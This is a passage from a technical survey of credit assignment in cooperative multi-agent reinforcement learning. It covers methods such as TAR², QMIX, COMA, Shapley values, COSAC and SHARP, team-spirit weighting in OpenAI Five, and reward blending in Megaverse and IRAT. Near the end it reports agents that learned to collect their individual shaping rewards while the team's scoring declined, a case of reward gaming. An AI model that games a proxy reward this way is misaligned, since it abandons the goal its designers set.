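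Kapoor and colleagues tested the method, TAR², on three simulated football tasks and three combat tasks, withholding all rewards until the end of each episode. It earned higher returns than the other redistribution methods on all six. On the football tasks, it also matched or beat agents that received rewards throughout the episode. Learning became unstable when they removed the rule that the redistributed pieces must add up to the total reward. They reported reward rather than matches won, so the results are more direct evidence of faster learning than of better play.

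Kapoor and colleagues make stronger theoretical claims for TAR² than their proofs support. They say that it is a form of potential-based shaping and so preserves the optimal policies, and that it never changes the direction in which training pushes an agent's policy. But they use the agent's accumulated share of the episode's final reward as the potential, and that depends on how the episode ends as well as on the current state. The extra rewards therefore add up to the agent's share of the final reward, which the agent can change, rather than canceling to a constant.

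The two sites show how this can go wrong. When both agents go north, weights of 1/2 give each agent 5 points. When A goes south, weights of 4/14 for A and 10/14 for B give A 4 points. These weights satisfy all the rules, but they reproduce the split reward, so A's reward falls from 5 to 4 while the team's rises from 10 to 14. The proof about the direction of training assumes that A's share is a fixed scaling factor, but here A's move south lowers it from 1/2 to 4/14. Such weights are plausible because they match the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint result, and part of the TAR² network is designed to approximate that value.

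In one version of the method, agents receive the redistributed reward on top of the original team reward. With the numbers above, A would then get 10 + 5 = 15 at North and 14 + 4 = 18 at South, so it would move to South. But if South were worth only 2, A would get 15 at North and 12 + 2 = 14 at South, so it would stay at North even though moving would raise the team score from 10 to 12. Fixed, equal shares would keep every agent's reward aligned with the team score, but the method that divided the reward equally stopped improving early in the football and combat tests.

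## Whether each member's contribution must be measured

Difference rewards and learned shares both measure what each agent adds to the team's result, which takes extra computation and can go wrong. The simplest alternative is a shared advantage, a single training signal based on how much better the team's result was than expected. The algorithm applies this signal unchanged to every action of every member, regardless of who did what. The main argument against a shared advantage is that it gets noisier as the team grows.

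### How noise grows with the team

Suppose a team's score G is the sum of N independent contributions, one from each agent, and that each contribution has the same variance σ²:

G = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so G has variance Nσ². An agent's own share is σ² ÷ Nσ² = 1/N, or a quarter in a team of four and 1% in a team of 100, and the rest is noise to that agent.

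The noise slows learning in proportion to team size. Suppose the better of two actions raises an agent's contribution by one standard deviation. If the agent saw only its own contribution, it would need to try each action about 8 times before the difference in averages was twice its standard error. With the team score, it would need about 72 tries of each action in a team of nine and 800 in a team of 100. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, derive the same linear growth in variance with team size for teams whose members act one after another and learn from a shared signal.

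The 1/N figure depends on the contributions being independent. When all agents work on the same problem, their contributions are not independent, because a hard problem lowers all of them. Training algorithms for language models often compare several attempts at the same problem, which removes this shared variation, but the noise from what teammates happened to do in each attempt remains.

### Lazy agents

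A shared reward can also stop an agent from learning. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, trained pairs of agents on simple tasks in small mazes. When a single learner controlled both agents, it could settle on a policy in which one agent did the work and the other did very little, which they called the lazy agent problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's experiments tend to get in its way and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns not to experiment.

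They compare this to a football team with two players who share a reward for goals. Suppose A scores with 60% of its shots and B with 20%. Each time B shoots instead of A, the team loses 0.4 goals on average, so B learns to leave the shooting to A. B then gets no practice, even if it could have become the better player. This differs from free-riding, in which an agent withholds effort because the burden of the effort outweighs what the agent gets back, whereas B has no such burden when it shoots.

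Measuring contributions helps with some lazy agents but not all. An agent that stands in a corner while its teammate collects apples gets 0 under the difference reward, so training no longer reinforces standing there. But each of B's shots loses the team 0.4 goals, and the difference reward includes that loss just as the team score does, so B needs some other reason to practise, such as episodes in which A is absent.

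### Dividing up the team's value

Sunehag and colleagues' remedy was to learn each agent's part of the team's expected return. In Q-learning, a Q-value is an estimate of the return that follows an action in a given situation. Their method, the value decomposition network, gives each agent its own Q-values and adds them up:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N

Training adjusts all the agents' networks together until the sum of their Q-values predicts the team's return. Each network receives only its own agent's observations and action, so it can account only for the part of the return that these predict. If agent A's moves determine how many apples the team gets and agent B stands still, A's Q-values will reflect the variation in the return, and nobody has to work out A's contribution separately.

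The sum also makes it easy to choose actions, because the total is highest when each agent picks the action with its own highest Q-value. Ten robots with five moves each then compare 50 values in total instead of nearly ten million combinations.

*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the sum with a second neural network that combines the agents' Q-values. The combination can take any monotonic form, meaning that raising one agent's Q-value never lowers the team's. The network's weights can't be negative, and they depend on the full state of the world, which is available during training. The agents can still choose actions separately. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a sum is a special case of monotonic mixing.

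The extra flexibility can lead agents to better choices. In one of Rashid and colleagues' tests, the first agent chose between two games. One always gave a reward of 7. The other gave 8 if both agents then chose their second action, and 0 or 1 otherwise. With the sum, the estimated value of the second game's best outcome was only 6.51, so agents would choose the first game. QMIX could represent the correct value of 8. It also outperformed the sum on combat tasks in StarCraft II, particularly in a task with several types of unit.

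However, monotonic mixing can't represent a team in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. The two-site problem, with North worth 10 and South 4, is one example. The table shows the closest fit each method could reach if all four combinations occurred equally often in training.

| A goes to | B goes to | Team score | Closest sum | Closest monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
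| North | North | 10 | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| North | South | 14 | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| South | North | 14 | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| South | South | 4 | 7.5 | 4 |

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that, when B's action is fixed, monotonic mixing always ranks the team's outcomes in the order of A's own Q-values. The true scores require A's Q-value for South to be higher than its Q-value for North when B is at North, and lower when B is at South. A has only one Q-value for each site, so no monotonic mixture can match the table.

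The monotonic fit is much closer than the sum, but the agents make the same mistake with either. Both have a higher Q-value for North, so both go there and the team gets 10 instead of 14. If B could see A's choice before making its own, its Q-values could depend on that choice and the problem would disappear.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, estimate an agent's contribution by asking how the team would have done if only that agent had acted differently. Their method, COMA, trains a critic, a network that estimates the team's return for any joint action. The critic sees the full state and is needed only during training. Agent i's advantage is

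Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ π(bᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, bᵢ)),

where s is the state, a is the joint action, and the sum runs over every action bᵢ that agent i could have taken, weighted by the probability π(bᵢ) that its policy gives to it. The other agents' actions a₋ᵢ stay the same throughout.

Suppose B is at North and A picks each site half the time. A's average result is (10 + 14) ÷ 2 = 12, so going south has an advantage of +2 and going north has an advantage of −2. If B is at South, the average is (14 + 4) ÷ 2 = 9, and going north has an advantage of +5. If A can observe B, it then learns to go to the site where B isn't.

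This is the same comparison as Wolpert and Tumer's Aristocrat Utility, which had the drawback that its average became wrong whenever the policy changed. COMA avoids this because it adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. Each action changes the policy in the direction ∇ log π(bᵢ), multiplied by the advantage. The expected effect of subtracting a baseline K that doesn't depend on the agent's own action is

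K × Σ π(bᵢ) ∇ log π(bᵢ) = K × ∇ Σ π(bᵢ) = K × ∇ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline therefore reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning, even though it depends on the current policy.

The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each action available to the agent being evaluated. For ten robots with five moves each, it outputs five values at a time. On StarCraft combat tasks, Foerster and colleagues found that COMA performed better on average than other methods with a similar design. But the critic has to learn from noisy team returns. It can average the noise over many episodes, but any errors in its estimates carry over to the credit each agent receives.

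### Shapley values

Credit based on changing or removing one agent can miss contributions that overlap. Suppose agents A and B have each found the same essential fact, and agent C can write the final answer if either of them passes it on. The team scores 1 if C works with at least one of the others, and 0 otherwise. Removing only A or only B leaves the score at 1 because the other still has the fact, while removing C drops it to 0. A and B therefore each get 0 credit and C gets 1, although the team would fail if A and B were both removed.

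The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team's members could join. Three agents can join in six orders, and in each order one agent's arrival raises the score from 0 to 1.

| Order of arrival | Agent that raises the score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C's Shapley value is therefore 4/6, and A and B each get 1/6 for finding the fact. The values add up to the team's score of 1.

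Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every possible subset of the team, which means 8 scores for three agents and 512 for nine. Shapley values can also steer agents wrongly, as in the two-site problem, where they equal the split reward. The difference reward avoids that mistake, but the agents' rewards then don't generally add up to the team's score.

### Training on the team's result alone

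One argument for a shared advantage is that it is right on average. An action that has no effect on the result occurs about as often in good attempts as in bad ones, so over many attempts the training algorithm raises and lowers its probability by similar amounts. A designer can therefore reduce the noise by collecting more attempts instead of estimating each member's contribution.

Two studies of StarCraft teams gave this approach early support. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, and Yu, Velu and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, trained agents on the team reward with PPO. The agents matched teams that used methods such as QMIX. PPO removes some noise by subtracting the return expected from the current situation from the team's actual return,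 but it doesn't calculate what each agent contributed. The StarCraft tasks reward a team for damage as it happens, so agents could learn whether an attack had worked before the battle ended.

Language-model teams are a harder test because a single run can contain millions of tokens and the reward may depend on only a few of them. Avalon-M1 is the most detailed study of a shared advantage in this setting, though the s³ teams also learn from a shared signal. The agents in Avalon-M1 are all copies of one model and coordinate through a common workspace and a message board.

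For most environments, Zarov and colleagues ran 16 attempts at each task and compared their total rewards. Every token that any agent generated in an attempt received the same advantage. If an organisation did better than the others in its group, training reinforced the work of both the specialist who fixed the program and a colleague who spent an hour on a dead end. Training excluded some individual faults, such as passages in which an agent repeated the same phrase many times, but it never estimated how much an agent had contributed.

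The time limit in the 147 training environments rose from two hours to just over five. After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. Both scores are averages over teams with zero, two, four and eight specialists, so the gain also includes the model's improvement when working alone. The largest gains were on research and finance tasks. On *FrontierFinance*, for example, the score rose from 24.1% to 41.5%.

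Zarov and colleagues also compared the trained model working as an organisation of eight specialists with the same model working alone. They added two controls. In the first, a single agent had to keep working until it had generated as many tokens as the organisation. In the second, the model made eight separate attempts and another copy of it chose one.

| Benchmark | One agent | Eight specialists | One agent, same number of tokens | Best of eight attempts, as chosen by the model |
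|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (search) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (software) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (terminal work) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On mathematical proofs, a single agent with the same number of tokens scored almost as high as the organisation, so the rise from 23.8% to 39.0% is weak evidence for teamwork. Overall, such an agent achieved four-fifths of the organisation's gain. The organisation had a clearer lead on professional work, which its members could divide, but did worse than one agent on the two software benchmarks in the table.

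### What the organisations learned

The shared advantage also changed how the agents organised themselves. In software-building environments, lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11% of the chief executive's hires. The lead usually wrote much of the program itself, making twice as many production tool calls as other specialists. Specialists read the lead's work record 15 times as often as another colleague's.

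Organisations also came to check their work more. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work and gave a verdict rose from 40% to 67%. In tasks that involved building software from scratch, the share of plans that gave each specialist a separate component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with separate stages for building, testing and reviewing rose from 22% to 49%. Specialists planned or offered to help teammates in 10% of runs at the start of training and about 60% near the end.

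A shared advantage suits changes of this kind because the choice of structure affects the whole team. If organisations with a lead engineer tend to score higher than others on the same task, training makes hiring one more likely without determining which of the lead's actions helped. However, Zarov and colleagues didn't establish that the new habits caused the higher scores. The system also started with a chief executive and tools for reporting to it, and the underlying model had presumably been trained on a lot of text about human companies.

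Sharing one set of weights may also have reduced the effect of the noise. Suppose nine copies of a model make similar choices and contribute independently to the score. The team score is three times as noisy as one agent's contribution, and adding the nine agents' updates triples the noise again, making it nine times larger in total. The useful parts of the updates point in the same direction, so they also add up to nine times as much, and the ratio of useful signal to noise is the same as for one agent working alone. Accurate individual credit would still improve this ratio threefold by removing the noise from teammates' contributions. Sharing weights helps less when agents have different roles and what helps the tester is of little use to the programmer.

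Zarov and colleagues needed large batches, which grew from 200 groups of attempts per step to as many as 900. They say that even these were small given the noise, and that it isn't clear whether the approach alone would work for hundreds of agents. They also lacked the computing power to train a single agent in the same environments with the same amount of computation, so it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from training the model as a team and how much from training it on these tasks at all. The study shows that a team can improve without individual credit, but they didn't train a version with individual credit to test whether it would improve faster.

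### Individual credit for language models

Deshmukh and colleagues made that comparison on a smaller scale. Their method, COSAC, applies to teams whose members act in a fixed order. It first fits a regression that predicts the team's reward as a sum of terms, one for each agent's action. To assess an agent, it samples what the later agents might do after the action that agent took and after the alternatives. The agent's credit is the difference between the average predicted rewards. The models have to generate more text for these samples, but nobody has to score them.

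In a simple simulated task, the experimenters gave each method the same number of reward evaluations and measured regret, which is how far the team's reward fell short of the best possible. C3, a competing method, replays the later agents' work in the real environment to see what would have happened.

| Agents in the team | Shared signal | COSAC | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.244 |
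| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.255 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.273 |

Individual credit became more useful as the team grew, as expected from the 1/N argument. But regret under the shared signal rose only slightly from two agents to ten, so the extra noise increased regret much less than would be expected from the variance alone. C3 did worst because its replays took up reward evaluations that the other methods used for learning.

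COSAC's regression has the same weakness as a value decomposition network. In one game, two agents earned 1 point if their action numbers were both even or both odd, and lost 1 point otherwise. A sum with one term per agent cannot represent this rule. Regret was 0.144 with such a sum and 0.104 with a shared signal, so inaccurate individual credit led to worse results here than no individual credit. When the experimenters added a term for each pair of actions, regret fell to 0.084. The number of these terms grows quickly with team size.

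They then trained teams of four small language models on ten science questions. The models answered in turn and could see earlier answers. When the reward depended on the team agreeing on the correct answer, the average reward during training (the area under the learning curve) was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with a shared signal, and the final rewards were 0.910 and 0.838. When the reward instead depended on individual correctness, COSAC's average was only slightly higher, at 0.757 against 0.738, and its final reward was slightly lower, at 0.903 against 0.922, with overlapping error margins.

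A test on ten programming tasks gave a larger difference in learning speed, with areas of 0.948 and 0.867, but the result was of borderline significance (p = 0.051). One task accounted for 81% of the gain, and the two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs. COSAC also used four times its default learning rate to make up for its smaller training signals. These results are better evidence that individual credit can speed up learning than that it produces a better final team.

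*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tests individual credit in teams with a planner and several workers, all running on one model with eight billion parameters. Its method, SHARP, hides one worker's contribution and checks whether the planner still reaches the right answer. In one example, a worker correctly looked up a population figure of 92%. With that report hidden, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker received a credit of 1. The planner's own credit depends on the average positive credit of its workers. Every agent also receives the team's reward and a small reward for valid tool calls.

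SHARP, which credits each agent individually, averaged 32.56 points on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a similar system that gives every agent the same reward. The gap was widest on *MuSiQue*, where SHARP scored 50.76 and MATPO scored 47.00. That test had only 200 questions, so the difference amounts to seven or eight of them. Individual credit raised the time for each training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds. MATPO could have trained on nearly twice as many batches in the same time, and the comparison doesn't show how much that extra training would have narrowed the gap. SHARP's teams did use about 9% fewer tokens after training.

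SHARP's name refers to Shapley values, but the method only removes one worker at a time from the full team. If two workers find the same fact, neither gets individual credit for it. After training, about 13% of worker calls had positive credit and 4% had negative credit. Removing any one of the other 83% or so made no difference to whether the answer was correct. Some of those calls may have been useless, but others may have duplicated useful work or helped with a question that the team got wrong anyway.

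The Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator in *Kimi K2.5*. Zarov and colleagues report that the team did this because it is hard to tell whose actions earned the reward, and because training all the agents together is unstable. The subagents stay unchanged, so they aren't rewarded for a teammate's work, but they also can't learn to cooperate better. The orchestrator's reward still depends partly on how well the subagents do, so a sensible division of work can earn a low reward if they do poorly.

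### A comparison that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train copies of one starting model in the same environments, with the same tools, and change only the training signal. Some teams would learn from a shared advantage and others from individual credit. Each method would get the same total computation, including any replays or extra samples, so a method with less overhead could do more training. Comparing the teams with a single agent trained using the same amount of computation would show whether training the model as a team helped at all.

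The experiment would need teams of different sizes, perhaps 2, 4, 8 and 16, because the argument for individual credit depends on noise increasing with team size. If the gap in final scores on new tasks widened as teams grew, designers would have good reason to measure contributions in larger teams. If individual credit only sped up early training, they could choose whichever method needed fewer resources. The tasks should include some that agents can divide cleanly and others in which the value of one agent's work depends on another's, since a method that credits agents separately could work well when tasks divide cleanly but mislead agents when their work is interdependent.

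## Ways to combine an agent's own reward with the team's

Designers often want to train each agent on both its own reward, which is easier to learn from, and the team score, which measures what the group should achieve. The usual approach merges the two into one number before training. Other methods combine the estimates, policies or updates that the learning algorithm derives separately from each.

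### Averaging and adding

The apple grid used a weighted average, in which an agent's combined reward is

r = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team mean.

Some designers instead leave the agent's own reward whole and add a share of the team's total:

r = own reward + α × team sum.

With matching weights, the two formulas rank outcomes in the same order. In a team of N agents, the team mean is the team sum divided by N, so the weighted average equals (1 − τ) × own reward + (τ ÷ N) × team sum. Dividing this by 1 − τ gives the additive formula with

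α = τ ÷ (N(1 − τ)).

Dividing the reward for every outcome by the same positive number can't change which outcome has the highest reward.

For example, when τ is 0.6, the matching α for two agents is 0.6 ÷ (2 × 0.4) = 0.75. Suppose neither agent is watering the apples and A starts to. A's own total falls from 4 apples to 3.5, and the team's rises from 8 to 9. The weighted average rises from 4 to 4.1 and the additive reward from 10 to 10.25, so A gains by watering under either reward. The table gives matching values of τ and α for a team of five, and the weight that the weighted average puts on each agent's result.

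| Team weight τ | Matching α | Weight of the agent's own result | Weight of each teammate's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.086 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 1 | None | 0.20 | 0.20 |

No finite α matches a team weight of τ = 1, because the additive formula always leaves some extra weight on the agent's own result. Even a little extra weight can matter when the team score is tied. Suppose agents A and B can reach rewards of (5, 1) or (3, 3), both with a mean of 3. At τ = 1, both agents are indifferent. At τ = 0.99, A gets 3.02 from the first outcome and 3 from the second, while B gets 2.98 and 3, so A prefers the first outcome and B prefers the second.

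The two formulas behave differently as the team grows. If α stays at 0.2, an agent's own point is always worth six times as much to it as a teammate's. If τ stays at 0.5, the ratio is six in a team of five but 21 in a team of twenty, because each teammate's result is a smaller part of the mean. A designer who wants the ratio to be the same for teams of different sizes should therefore keep α constant.

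The size of the combined reward differs too. Averaging redistributes the agents' rewards without changing their total, while adding increases the total. At τ = 0.8, the matching additive reward is five times as large as the average. This makes no difference to an algorithm that rescales rewards before learning from them. Otherwise, the larger reward makes each update larger and weakens the effect of any fixed bonus for trying varied actions.

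The weight matters much less if the agent's own reward is a difference reward. When the agent changes its action, its own reward and the team score change by the same amount, so any weighted average of them does too. With such a reward, the weight affects only how noisy the combined reward is.

### Weights for self, team and population

Agents can also belong to a team within a larger population, such as a pair of robots in a fleet. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, give each agent a list of weights that they call its credo. For an agent with one team, the combined reward is

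r = ψ × own reward + φ × team mean + ω × population mean,

where the three weights add up to 1. An agent in several teams has a separate weight for each.

Suppose six agents work in teams of two, with weights of 0.2 for self, 0.4 for the team and 0.4 for the population. The table shows how much each agent's result contributes to one agent's reward.

| Whose result | Through own reward | Through team mean | Through population mean | Total weight |
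|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 0.2 | 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2 | 0.4 ÷ 6 = 0.067 | 0.467 |
| Its teammate's | 0 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.267 |
| Each of the four outsiders' | 0 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

The credo gives self a weight of only 0.2, but the agent's own result has a total weight of 0.467 because it appears in all three terms. The teammate's result appears in two of them. A designer who reads the credo's weights as priorities could therefore badly underestimate how selfish the agents are.

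To avoid this, the designer can choose the total weights first and work backwards. Suppose the agent's own result should count 0.4, its teammate's 0.2 and each outsider's 0.1. Outsiders count only through the population mean, so ω must be 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. The teammate needs another 0.1 through the team mean, so φ must be 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. These two terms also give the agent's own result a weight of 0.2, so ψ must be 0.2 to bring it to 0.4. If no weight is negative, no credo can make an agent give its teammate's result more weight than its own.

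Using means instead of sums also prevents larger groups from dominating just because they have more members. If the same credo used sums, the agent's own result would have a weight of 1, its teammate's 0.8 and each outsider's 0.4. The four outsiders would then account for 47% of the total weight instead of 27%.

The weights reflect how much each reward matters only if the rewards have comparable scales. Radke and colleagues ensure this by building the team and population rewards from the agents' own rewards. If the team reward measures something else, the designer has to compare the scales directly. For example, a delivery robot might earn 1 point for each metre it drives towards its next address, while the team earns 1 point if the whole fleet finishes on time. With a weight of 0.9 on the team's reward and 0.1 on its own, the robot gains 0.9 if the fleet finishes on time and 0.1 for each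 metre it drives. If keeping the fleet on schedule meant giving up ten metres of driving, the robot would get a higher reward by continuing to drive, even though the team's reward has nine times the weight of its own.

Radke and colleagues tested such credos in social dilemmas. Some populations did better when agents kept some weight on their own reward or their team's.

### OpenAI Five and team spirit

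The best-known use of the weighted average is OpenAI Five, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021). Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. In a match of about 45 minutes, each of OpenAI's agents chose about 20,000 actions. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. In April 2019 the system beat the reigning world champions two games to none, and a few days later it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games.

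Berner and colleagues wanted the agents to win, but a single reward at the end of a long match would have made learning slow, so they rewarded events that human players generally consider good. Each hero's total from these events was its own reward in the weighted average above, which combined it with the mean for the team's five heroes. They call τ "team spirit". They also subtracted the average reward of the opposing heroes, so one team's gain was always the other's loss.

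Some events gave a team reward to every hero, such as 5 points each for winning. Others gave a solo reward only to the hero concerned, such as −1 for dying or 0.006 for each unit of gold collected. Raising τ doesn't change a team reward, because the mean of five equal amounts is that same amount. It does shrink a solo reward for the hero that earned it, and when τ reaches 1, four-fifths of that reward goes to teammates. A team reward listed as 1 point then gives the team five points in total, while a solo reward listed as 1 point gives it only one.

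So the team weight also changed which sacrifices were worthwhile. A win was worth as much to a hero as avoiding five of its own deaths at τ = 0, and 25 at τ = 1, where each death reduced the hero's reward by only 0.2. Raising the weight in a system like this makes agents share more of their reward and also makes shared events more valuable compared with individual ones.

Berner and colleagues also corrected the list of rewards for double counting. Killing an enemy hero brings gold and experience, which already earned rewards. They found the combined reward too high, so they gave the kill itself a reward of −0.6.

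#### Why the weight started low

OpenAI Five began with a team weight of 0.3 and ended at 1. Berner and colleagues wanted a final weight of 1 so that agents would choose actions for the whole team's success. They started with a lower weight because it reduced the variance of the updates early in training and gave each agent a clearer signal about its own fighting skills.

A simple model shows how much clearer. Suppose the five heroes' rewards are independent and equally variable. The agent's own result has a weight of 1 − 0.8τ and each teammate's has a weight of τ ÷ 5, so the agent's own part of the variance is

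(1 − 0.8τ)² ÷ [(1 − 0.8τ)² + 4(τ ÷ 5)²].

The agent's own results account for 98% of the variance in its reward at τ = 0.3, 90% at 0.5, 56% at 0.8 and 20% at 1, where the reward is fully shared and each of the N agents contributes 1/N of the variance. Moderate sharing therefore adds little noise, and most of the noise appears at higher values of τ. Heroes in Dota 2 fight side by side and receive some rewards together, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the game.

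Berner and colleagues compared different fixed weights early in training. They measured skill on a scale where an agent that acts at random scores 0 and a difference of about 8 points means the stronger side wins 80% of games. A weight of 0 gave the fastest progress at first, but weights of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. The run with a weight of 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 soonest. These results support starting with a low weight, but such early runs could not test the hypothesis that a weight of 1 would be best later.

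#### The second agent

After the match against the champions, OpenAI trained another agent, Rerun, from scratch. The original agent, OpenAI Five, had gone through more than twenty major changes to the game and the network during ten months of training, whereas Rerun had the final version of both from the start. Rerun's team weight stayed at 0.3 for 13 days, until its rating reached 210, and then rose to 0.8 over a day or two. OpenAI planned to raise the weight to 1 later, but Rerun overtook OpenAI Five first, and OpenAI stopped training when Rerun was winning over 98% of the games between them.

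The stronger of the two agents therefore never trained at full team weight. This shows that agents can reach this level of play while their own results count more than twice as much as each teammate's. It doesn't show that a weight of 0.8 is better than 1, because the original agent's training differed in many other ways. Berner and colleagues say that Rerun's schedule was far from optimised.

Rerun's skill also declined when heroes began using Divine Rapier, an item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and can end up with a teammate or an opponent. The original agent had no such decline. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item makes rewards more variable and harder to predict because it changes hands so easily. The original agent encountered it only after its team weight had reached 1. At that weight, one teammate's loss and another's gain cancel out in the mean, which would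 fit their explanation, but they did not test it.

They also tried picking the team weight at random from four values for each training game and giving the agent that value as an input. They hoped this would produce a variety of selfish and selfless games, but soon decided it wasn't helping. The input stayed in the network at a fixed setting. Months later, a member of the team found that replacing the input's 128 learned numbers with zeros raised the agent's win rate to about 55% against the unmodified version, while its reward stayed about the same. Training optimized only the reward, so it would not have favored this change. Even with a team weight of 1, agents are trained on the mean of the rewards the designers listed, which is not quite the same as training them to win.

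### Megaverse

In *Megaverse*, Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues (2021) tried the same formula on very different problems. Megaverse is a fast simulator of three-dimensional worlds that agents see in first person, and its eight test tasks include searching mazes, collecting objects and crossing obstacle courses. The researchers trained teams of two and four agents with and without team spirit. When they used it, they raised the weight from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps.

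Sharing rewards made no difference or hurt performance on seven of the eight tasks. Petrenko and colleagues attribute the harm to harder credit assignment. In the maze and collecting tasks, agents could do well while ignoring each other, so each agent's own reward already encouraged the right behavior, and sharing mostly added noise. Some of the other tasks were so hard that agents learned little with or without sharing.

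The exception was a task in which agents stacked boxes into a tower. A box placed at height h earned 2ʰ points for the agent that placed it, so the top places were worth the most. When each agent received only its own reward, the agents competed for these places. Two agents did about as well as one, and four did consistently worse. Sharing rewards improved results for both team sizes, as expected when one agent's gain comes at another's expense.

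The weight also rose much faster in Megaverse than in Dota 2. Rerun trained for more than 400 billion steps of play at a weight of 0.3 (15,000 rounds, each with 32 updates on nearly a million steps). The Megaverse agents went from 0 to 1 in a billion steps. Their tasks were simpler, so they may have needed much less training, but agents on the harder tasks still had few skills when their rewards became fully shared. Because the experiment used one schedule and three training runs per condition, it can't separate the effect of sharing rewards from the effect of sharing them too soon.

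### Separate critics

A fixed formula for combining the two rewards needs a weight chosen before training begins, and finding a good one by trial and error takes many training runs. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, argue that a single combined reward also makes learning unstable, because the policy can switch back and forth between favoring the individual reward and favoring the team reward.

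DE-MADDPG trains separate critics, the networks that estimate future return, for the team's reward and each agent's own reward. All agents share the team critic, which receives everyone's observations and actions. Each agent's own critic receives only that agent's observation and action. The algorithm calculates how a small change in the agent's action would affect each estimate, adds the two effects and adjusts the agent's policy accordingly.

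Sheikh and Bölöni tested this with four simulated bodyguards who protect a moving VIP in a crowd of ten bystanders. The team reward falls as the threat to the VIP rises. Each bodyguard also loses a point whenever it is too close to or too far from the VIP. The table shows average team rewards, where 0 would mean no threat. TD3 corrects a critic's tendency to overestimate returns, and PER trains more often on surprising events.

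| Setting | One critic per agent, combined reward | Separate critics | Separate critics with TD3 and PER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | −7.59 | −6.27 | −4.87 |
| Random landmarks | −7.67 | −6.34 | −4.43 |
| Street | −3.43 | −2.66 | −2.13 |
| Single attacker | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Sheikh and Bölöni report improvements of 55% to 100%, but those figures compare the first column with the last and so include the two extra techniques. In the shopping mall, separate critics alone reduced the threat by 17%, about half of the total reduction. They reduced the bodyguards' own penalties there more, from 1.44 to 0.30. Keeping the right distance is an easy skill, but mixing its reward with the team's seems to have made it hard to learn.

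Using separate critics also fixes the weights at one to one, although Sheikh and Bölöni say it removes the need for a weight. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so two accurate critics push the policy in the same direction as one accurate critic trained on the agent's own reward plus the team reward. Doubling the scale of the team reward would still double its influence, so a designer who uses this method still has to make the scales comparable. The method's benefit is that each critic has a simpler prediction to learn.

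### Two policies that learn from each other

*Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separates the rewards more completely. Its method, IRAT, is for tasks in which only the team score matters but arrives too rarely to learn from. Each agent has an individual policy, which learns from the agent's own frequent rewards, and a team policy, which learns only from the team reward.

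During training, the individual policy chooses the actions, and the team policy learns from the results. Because the team policy might have acted differently, the algorithm reweights each event. If the individual policy shoots with probability 0.5 and the team policy would shoot with probability 0.25, the shot counts half as much.

Two penalties keep the policies close together. Early in training, the stronger one pulls the team policy towards the individual policy, so that the team policy learns basic skills. That penalty gradually weakens while the other strengthens and pulls the individual policy towards actions that earn team rewards. The algorithm also limits updates that would push the two policies further apart. After training, the agents use only the team policy.

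One of the tests shows why a fixed weight may not be enough. Three agents earn a team reward of 20 if they all reach a small target together. Their individual rewards encourage them to approach the target and avoid touching one another, but the target is only a fifth of an agent's size, so they can't all reach it without colliding. The individual rewards therefore help at first but later hinder the team. Agents trained on the team reward alone never learned anything useful because they almost never received that reward, and agents trained on individual rewards did worse as they got better at avoiding collisions. IRAT's teams earned far more than the others.

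The main test was a five-a-side football game on half a pitch. The team earned a point for each goal, and players earned individual rewards for good positions, passes, shots and possession. IRAT's teams averaged six goals per game within 5 million training steps, while every other method needed at least 20 million. Teams trained only on individual rewards improved quickly, but their scoring declined after about 15 million steps as they found better ways to collect those rewards. Adding the team and individual rewards together, or using a separate critic for each, also gave a quick start but a lower final score.

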